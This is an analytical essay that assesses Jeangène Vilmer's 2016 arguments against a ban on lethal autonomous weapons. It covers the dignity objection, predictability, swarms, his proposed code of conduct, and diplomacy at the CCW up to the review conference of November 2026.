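The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) takes a distinction from the ICRC. Some objections depend on the limits of the technology and may lapse as it improves, while others would hold however capable the machines became. Christof Heyns raised an objection of the second kind. In 2013 he asked whether it was "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average, and in Geneva he said that doing so reduces humans to objects.

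Supporters of this view often cite the Martens Clause. Jeangène Vilmer reads the clause as a reminder that other international norms still apply when no convention covers a weapon, and he denies that it can justify a ban. The wording partly supports him, since it doesn't name or forbid any weapon. But it does invoke public conscience, so a delegate who appeals to public conscience is citing a legal text, though a vague one.

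He also complains that nobody defines dignity or explains how a machine violates it, and that the 2016 panel on ethics included no philosophers. He wishes someone had asked Heyns whether indiscriminate bombing by humans is always preferable to a targeted strike by a LAWS, even if the bombing kills far more civilians. He put a similar question to Sparrow at a Toronto conference in March 2014. Jeangène Vilmer says that Sparrow, who did not justify the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had to conclude that they respected their victims' dignity more than any LAWS strike would, because the bombers had pilots.

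Sparrow's published argument is more careful than this exchange suggests. He concedes that machines might reliably distinguish targets in restricted settings such as anti-submarine warfare, and that LAWS are therefore not inherently indiscriminate. His objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons. The duty to spare civilians comes from this respect, since a soldier who asks whether someone is a legitimate target already acknowledges that person's humanity. Sparrow argues that if a machine chooses the target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and the relationship between killer and killed is missing.

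Sparrow immediately raises the difficulty that, if a LAWS is only a tool, the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know who is there either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. So for weapons without real agency, Sparrow relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what counts as contempt. He believes most people already see killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin, and that this is enough to support a treaty. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of LAWS might prefer, and that the case would lapse if the revulsion faded.

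His main evidence for the revulsion is Charli Carpenter's poll. Like PAX, he leaves out the word "totally" when he cites it. The poll cannot show that people elsewhere share the convention, or that the convention covers partially autonomous weapons.

The counterexample does not refute Sparrow, because his principle of respect also forbids indiscriminate bombing. He can condemn both attacks without preferring either. But the example does show that his view sometimes requires refusing the option that kills fewer people. Sparrow accepts this openly in Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). When the interviewer asks about machines that would save civilians, he answers that we should not firebomb an enemy kindergarten even if the shock ended the war and saved lives.

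The kindergarten analogy is limited because the children are the targets, whereas a LAWS might attack a combatant whom a soldier could lawfully kill. A harder case for Sparrow would compare a lawful artillery strike likely to kill ten civilians with a machine strike likely to kill two. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, argue along these lines that if sending soldiers would be permissible and LAWS would probably kill fewer civilians, then sending the LAWS is consistent with respect. They also call the moral distinction between LAWS and accepted weapons "illusory".

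In his reply, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow grants that the usual arguments for calling a weapon evil in itself have problems. Even landmines can spare civilians if an army marks and fences the minefield. His case therefore depends heavily on what killing by machine expresses, and Jenkins and Purves have the stronger argument when the machine would clearly spare civilians.

Jeangène Vilmer cites all three papers in a footnote to his remark about "a belief without reason", but they do not support it. Sparrow gives reasons and says where they are weak. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins are fairer when they say in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why death by machine should differ morally from death at a soldier's hands.

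### Would armies refuse unpredictable weapons?

All states in Geneva agreed that autonomy brings some unpredictability, and opponents of LAWS thought this was reason enough for a ban. Jeangène Vilmer's first answer is that soldiers are unpredictable too. The legal scholar Neha Jain told the 2016 meeting that "every human is a wild card". His second answer, taken from France, is that a fully autonomous weapon would have no link to its commanders, who need to know what is happening and to control it. Such a weapon would be unpredictable and therefore militarily useless, so states would not field it.

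Predictability is a matter of degree, but Jeangène Vilmer treats it as something a weapon either has or lacks. Armies can accept less of it in return for speed or reach, and an army that is losing may accept much less. A commander may know that a weapon will destroy most of the vehicles in a valley without knowing which ones, and for many purposes that is enough. The errors that make a weapon useless to its owner are also not always the ones that endanger civilians. Jeangène Vilmer expected armies to be deterred by civilian deaths because killing civilians loses them the population's support, but that support matters less in a war between regular armies than in counterinsurgency, where it matters greatly.

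Sparrow describes several pressures on militaries to give up human control so that their weapons keep working. An enemy can jam a drone's communications link or attack the satellites that carry it. Submarines in combat must stay silent to avoid detection, which makes remote control nearly impossible. Air combat may become too fast for human reactions. The lack of a link to a human operator, which France considered a fatal defect, is in these cases the reason for having the weapon.

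Jeangène Vilmer's evidence that armies hold back is weak. The US army sent SWORDS, an armed ground robot, to Iraq in 2007 and later withdrew it for dangerous behaviour. But a human operator controlled its gun, and it had already reached a war zone. The Brimstone missile is a better example, because the British defence minister had it modified for Afghanistan so that an operator chose the target. However, killing civilians was politically damaging in that war.

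More recent evidence points the other way. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London writes that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza sped up the rollout of military AI and that reports of autonomous weapons in the field were increasing. According to the ICRC, armies already use such weapons, and users will probably not know exactly who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a January 2026 memo in which the Pentagon orders officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, including for "kill chain execution".

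None of this shows that a state has fielded a fully autonomous weapon as France defines the term, so his narrow prediction may still be correct. But he was wrong to draw reassurance from it, because states have accepted weapons whose exact targets they cannot foresee.

### Swarms and other security risks

Jeangène Vilmer takes most of the other security risks less seriously. Afghanistan and Pakistan feared that LAWS would make it easier to start a war, India feared an arms race, and others worried that weak states would turn to unconventional methods. He replies that nobody offered a precise scenario and that none of these risks is specific to LAWS. Sparrow agrees that remotely piloted drones also risk making wars easier to start.

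Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security illustrated the risk of accidental escalation by reminding delegates of 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning systems reported five American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, a check that an automated response would have lacked. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch.

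Jeangène Vilmer thinks the gravest danger is swarms, large numbers of coordinated LAWS that overwhelm an enemy's defences. When China asked how anyone could face tens of thousands of them, Dan Saxon of Leiden University answered that no one could.

This danger is hard to reconcile with the claim that unpredictable weapons are useless. An attacker using a swarm needs to predict only that enough machines will get through, not what each one will do.

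### The code of conduct

His code takes the Montreux Document on private military companies as its model. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* proposes eight conditions:

- **Targets.** Use LAWS only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks or air-defence batteries. Exclude objects that become targets through their location, purpose or use, such as an ambulance that fighters have taken over.
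- **Setting.** Use them at sea, in the air, in space or in the desert, and never in cities.
- **Reversible activation.** Humans must be able to switch off the firing function and cancel an attack.
- **Limits.** Restrict how long and where the weapon operates.
- **Doubt.** When something unforeseen happens, the weapon stops and consults its commander, on the rule "if in doubt, do not fire".
- **Recording.** The system keeps a record of its actions.
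- **Training.** Those who launch and command LAWS learn IHL.
- **Subsidiarity.** Use LAWS only where humans cannot make the decision themselves, for example because they lack time or communications have failed.

The ICRC proposes similar limits on targets, area, duration and situations, but wants them to be binding. It would also ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Jeangène Vilmer's first condition comes close to the ban on targeting people, since all his examples of targets are objects. The ICRC would also limit the scale of use, whereas his eight conditions do not restrict the number of LAWS in an attack, so a swarm at sea could satisfy them as easily as a single weapon.

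An enemy warship on the open sea is military by nature, few civilians are near it, and the commander can confine the weapon to a patrol area for a few hours. Even against this seemingly ideal target, the weapon would have to tell whether the ship can still fight, or consult its commander. Sparrow points out that a ship whose guns have been destroyed, or whose crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that can fight. The code's last condition is also an obstacle. Warships move slowly, so a human with a working link usually has time to decide, and the code then forbids leaving the decision to the machine.

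A tank in a school yard also meets the first condition, but an attack on it could kill children. Jeangène Vilmer raised this case in 2014 and answered that commanders need only control where they send the weapon. The second condition would rule out the attack in a city, but a school may stand in a desert village, and refugees may walk into an area that was empty at launch. Sparrow adds that the tank may be a disused one that children climb on.

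The rule about doubt helps only if the system detects that something is wrong. Sparrow argues that a machine we cannot trust to make a moral judgement cannot be trusted to detect when its judgement is unreliable. The rule would not stop a system that recognises the tank but has no concept of a playground. Jeangène Vilmer concedes that an adversary could also exploit the rule by staging unforeseen situations to paralyse the weapons. Sassòli thought that this would not necessarily count as unlawful deception.

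The best protection for the children in the village is therefore a person who sees the yard and cancels the attack. Customary IHL requires armies to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the attack may harm civilians excessively. In 2014, Jeangène Vilmer allowed for a mode in which nobody watches but someone can still intervene. That would not save the children, because someone who isn't watching doesn't know when to intervene.

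If the link to the weapon fails, two of the conditions conflict:

| Situation | Can a human cancel the attack? | Is a human unable to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Link works, enough time | Yes | No |
| Link works, too little time | Perhaps only later shots | Yes |
| Link cut | No | Yes |

Reversible activation requires the link to work, but under the last condition, the link's failure is a reason to use LAWS. Both conditions can hold only in the middle row, which describes missile defence, and even there only in part. France did not count missile defence as LAWS.

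Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged that a permanent connection is "counter-intuitive", since one purpose of autonomy is to keep a weapon working when communications fail. His answer is that he expects any future LAWS to have a human supervisor, because he claims a fully autonomous weapon would be useless. The code therefore depends on that claim, which is the weakest part of his case. If jamming leads armies to want weapons that work without a link, no human will be supervising those weapons when the link is jammed.

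He could have removed the conflict by requiring a LAWS to stop firing whenever it loses contact and deleting communication failure from the last condition. The code would then be consistent, but an enemy could disable the weapon with a jammer.

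## Why he expected no ban, and what happened after 2016

Jeangène Vilmer proposed a code because he thought states would never agree on a ban. His reasons, which Jeangène Vilmer gives in several places in the 2016 article, form this argument:

1. The CCW works by consensus, so one party can block a ban.
2. The powerful states that could build LAWS oppose a ban.
3. None of the 14 states that wanted one in April 2016 could build LAWS, or would be able to soon.
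4. Civilian research on AI will bring the technology to market anyway, and armies will then have it.
5. More and more states will therefore be able to build LAWS. As long as nobody has used such weapons, nobody can show that they do harm, so these states will probably oppose a ban as well.

He concluded that the GGE would not produce a moratorium.

The consensus rule prevents a ban only inside the CCW, and states have twice avoided it by negotiating elsewhere. Wareham recalls that the parties adopted a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, after which Canada started separate talks that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. When the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started separate talks that led to a convention in 2008. The opposition of powerful states is a more lasting obstacle, because they can refuse to join a treaty wherever others negotiate it, and a ban on LAWS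 without the states that build them would have little direct effect.

The convention also offers a way to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign is now called, points out that under Article 8 any state can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must ask all the parties for their views. If a majority of them agree, currently at least 65, a negotiating conference takes place. But the majority cannot make the others accept what the conference produces.

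The fourth premise shows that a ban on developing the technology would be hard to enforce, but it is a weaker argument against a ban on use. Civilian industry also makes the ingredients of poison gas, yet states have outlawed chemical weapons. The fifth premise holds only while nobody has used LAWS, as he says himself. If armies used them and civilians died, states might change their minds.

In the French version of his 2014 essay, Jeangène Vilmer made two further objections to any treaty. First, it would bind only the states that signed it, and they could attach reservations. He thought the greatest threat probably came from armed groups, which a treaty would not bind. Second, it would be difficult to verify on the ground. The English version leaves out both objections and says that a preventive ban "might not be respected", where the French says that it would not be.

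Both objections apply equally to his own code. Armed groups would not follow it, and outsiders could not easily check whether a weapon had stopped to consult its commander. The code would require weapons to record their actions, which would help investigators, but a treaty could require the same.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners often cited the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that public pressure can produce a ban. Jeangène Vilmer answered in 2014 that mines had already killed and were still killing millions of civilians, which showed that they violated the rule of distinction. LAWS had not yet done anything. This difference explains why the campaign against LAWS had no victims to show governments, unlike the campaign against mines.

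Jeangène Vilmer writes that a preventive ban on LAWS would be unusual but not unique, and names the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as the precedent. He then argues only about mines and has no answer to the laser ban, which is a better precedent. Yet the French text claims that any attempt to ban weapons that do not exist, because of an unproven risk, is bound to fail. The laser protocol is a counterexample, and the ICRC (2026) cites it to show that early action works.

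He could have replied that the lasers were easier to give up. Banning them deprived armies of one narrow way of injuring people. Autonomy can be added to almost any weapon and could make it faster and more resistant to jamming, so states have much more to lose. This would explain why a preventive ban on LAWS is difficult, but not why it would be impossible.

### Where states stood in April 2016

Wareham's record of the third meeting confirms the count of 14 and shows how varied the other positions were:

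| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Preventive ban | Algeria, Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Holy See, Mexico, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Palestine, Zimbabwe |
| No deployment without meaningful human control, but no moratorium | Netherlands |
| A ban is premature, or not the best approach for now | Canada, France, Italy, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| No support for a preventive ban; a "step-by-step approach" | Israel |
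| Formal talks are premature | Russia |

Five of the 14 (Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua) joined during that week, raising the number of supporters by more than half. But a few months later, *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* predicted that the pool of potential supporters would shrink.

Egypt's delegate asked why it was so difficult to ban LAWS first, if everyone agreed that they did not exist. The British delegate thought it "too soon to ban something we cannot define". The Dutch argued that a moratorium might slow useful civilian technology without stopping the weapons, and Jeangène Vilmer adopts this argument. Wareham adds that the Netherlands promised to review its policy in five years, which Jeangène Vilmer does not mention.

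He also reports that Russia wanted nothing beyond a "discussion" and did not rule out withdrawing if the group began to negotiate anything binding. Wareham records milder words from the closing session, where Russia's delegate called more formal talks "premature" because positions still conflicted. The two accounts are compatible, because much of the bargaining took place in off-the-record consultations, which he could follow as a member of the French delegation.

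The German chair needed four drafts and three rounds of these consultations to get the recommendations through. China's delegate was not satisfied with the result but "could live with it". Under the text, the review conference in December "may decide to establish" a GGE, which would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The text also lists subjects for the group, including a working definition, ethics, the risk of an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

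France thus achieved both of its aims, the GGE and no mention of a preventive ban, but the second success was limited. The group's mandate to discuss "options" allowed it to consider a ban, and supporters of a ban continued to propose one.

### Delay or prudence?

NGOs believed that some governments were stalling. Human Rights Watch denounced "five misconceptions" that it thought states used to slow the process. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, argued that the states that wanted to slow or even prevent progress were mostly rich and militarily advanced, and that some defined LAWS in such futuristic terms that no weapon they might build would count. Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom said that LAWS were far in the future or doubted that they would ever exist, although Israel already had the Harpy drone and Britain was developing the Taranis.

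Jeangène Vilmer replied that waiting was prudent while so little was known. In 2016 it is hard to tell prudence from stalling, because a government with either motive will ask for more discussion. The difference should show later, since a prudent government reconsiders when new evidence appears, as the Dutch undertook to do. By November 2026, when The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported alarm over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules. They may have had good military reasons, but they could no longer argue that the weapons did not exist.

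### "The" forum or "an" forum

The first German draft called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for LAWS. Seven states (Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand) asked for "an appropriate forum" instead, so that other bodies could take up the subject too. Jeangène Vilmer sees this as part of the abolitionists' search for a friendlier forum than Geneva, the "leakage" he warned France about.

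Mexico's position supports his reading, since its delegate wanted a treaty and said that states need not negotiate it in the CCW. But Austria, Brazil and New Zealand were not among the 14 states calling for a ban. Some states also had other reasons to involve bodies besides the CCW. Algeria, Ireland and Spain stressed human rights law or the role of the Human Rights Council. Pakistan asked whether the General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament could help with the risks to international security, which a treaty on humanitarian law does not cover well.

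He does not say how the dispute ended. According to Wareham, the final text made LAWS a priority for the CCW "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". The seven states therefore got most of what they wanted.

### The Montreux model

Jeangène Vilmer forecast that the GGE would produce a non-binding "Geneva Document" on the relevant legal obligations and good practices for LAWS, modeled in name and form on the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. He did not expect the GGE to end with nothing, because that would call into question the years that states had spent on LAWS in the CCW.

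Seventeen states, including the United States, China and France, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008, in a process that Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had started. Its first part restates the duties that states already have under international law when private military and security companies operate in armed conflict. For example, a state cannot escape its obligations under international humanitarian law by hiring a contractor. The second part recommends good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct and staff training before hiring it. The document states that it is not legally binding and creates no new obligations, so a state breaks no law by ignoring the good practices. The duties in the first part still bind states through the treaties or custom they come from.

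The Montreux model fits LAWS less well than contractors. The existing law on contractors was fairly clear, and states mainly needed a reminder of it. With LAWS, states disagree about how much human control the law requires, so they would have to settle this main question before writing the first part of a Geneva Document, or leave it out. The seventeen states also wrote the Montreux Document outside any consensus body, and others joined later. Willing states could write a Geneva Document the same way, but that would take the subject out of the CCW, and Jeangène Vilmer wanted France to prevent that.

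In arguing that the talks had to produce something, he also overlooks a third possibility, that states would renew them. A new mandate lets states avoid admitting failure without committing to a text.

### From the GGE to the rolling text

The review conference of December 2016 created the GGE, and Russia stayed in the talks. The group's first important result was a list of eleven guiding principles. Jeangène Vilmer dates their adoption to September 2019, the date on the printed report, but the group agreed on them in August and the parties to the convention endorsed them in November.

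The principles affirm that IHL applies to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must check the legality of new weapons. Another principle says that measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, a concern the Dutch had raised in 2016. The last calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", with the indefinite article that the seven states had asked for.

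In December 2021, the ICRC and several NGOs pressed the parties to start negotiating a treaty. The parties agreed only to continue their discussions, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

In 2022, Jeangène Vilmer wrote that eight years of debate had produced no consensus. He still thought a preventive ban illusory because the great powers opposed it, and he described Russia as almost obstructive, since it wanted fewer days of meetings. He counted about thirty supporters of a ban, twice as many as in 2016. They were mostly small states of the global South and included no great power, except arguably China, which supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them.

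He also believed that his code was taking shape and cited the guiding principles as evidence. They are non-binding, as he had predicted, but they omit the core of his code, which was limits on the targets that LAWS may attack and the places where armies may use them. The principles resemble the first part of the Montreux Document much more than the second.

France changed its position in the same year. With Germany, the Netherlands and other European states, it proposed that the CCW's parties outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. In 2016, France had worked to keep any mention of a ban out of the recommendations. France had always said that no army would want the weapons it now proposed to outlaw, so the change was smaller than it looks. But France did accept that a text on LAWS could include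 a prohibition.

Meanwhile, the subject had begun to spread to other forums, as Jeangène Vilmer had warned. It went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. More than 160 states backed a resolution on the risks of LAWS in 2023, according to Rachel Wolf of Fox News. A second resolution, dated 2 December 2024 (Klare 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), called for informal talks in New York. Officials from 96 countries attended the talks on 12 and 13 May 2025 (Human Rights Watch 2025). A later resolution had the support of 156 states.

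These resolutions are not binding, and the Assembly's talks in New York put pressure on the CCW in Geneva without replacing it. After 156 states voted for one of the resolutions, Stop Killer Robots itself turned to the remaining sessions of the GGE and urged states to launch negotiations at the CCW's next review conference.

In Geneva, the GGE worked on the rolling text under a mandate to develop "a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The final report of September 2026 includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that, after objections from states including Russia and the United States, the report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons or to ethical considerations, and covers only IHL instead of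 international law as a whole.

The references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Jeangène Vilmer had called predictability the idea behind all his safeguards, and he had expected armies to insist on it in their own interest. Some of the states with the most advanced weapons would not accept even a mention of it in a non-binding report. Their refusal casts doubt on his assumption that states would agree on good practices much more easily than on law.

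### What supporters of a treaty want

By 2026, far more states wanted a binding treaty than had ever asked for a complete ban:

| What the states support | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive ban on LAWS | 14 | April 2016 |
| Preventive ban on LAWS | About 30 | 2022 |
| Moving to negotiations on binding rules | 76 | September 2026 |
| A legally binding instrument | 98 | November 2026 |

According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the 76 states were parties to the CCW. That is a majority of the 128 parties and more than Article 8 requires. The latest figure is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference.

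A treaty need not ban all LAWS. Most supporters of one want to prohibit only some of them, in particular weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) explains. Rules would limit the use of the rest, so an army could keep a missile-defence system or a loitering munition that met the conditions.

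In 2016, Jeangène Vilmer compared a ban or moratorium with a non-binding code, but he did not consider a binding treaty that would regulate autonomous weapons without banning them. His premises about capable states apply mainly to a ban. A state that builds autonomous weapons has good reason to reject a treaty that would take them all away, but it might accept one that regulates them and also binds its rivals. Some apparently would, since the states that said they were ready to negotiate in 2025, in a statement that Brazil presented to the CCW, included some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots.

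### The decision of 21 November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. The parties agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

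The News International, which carried the Reuters report, reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, so the parties left the legal force of the rules undecided.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

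The decision goes further than the 2021 one because the parties now have a deadline and have agreed to develop rules. It does not yet refute Jeangène Vilmer's forecast, since the result will also require consensus and any state that opposes binding rules can still block them. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did when the CCW did not produce the bans they wanted. Jeangène Vilmer warned France about this kind of "leakage" in 2016.
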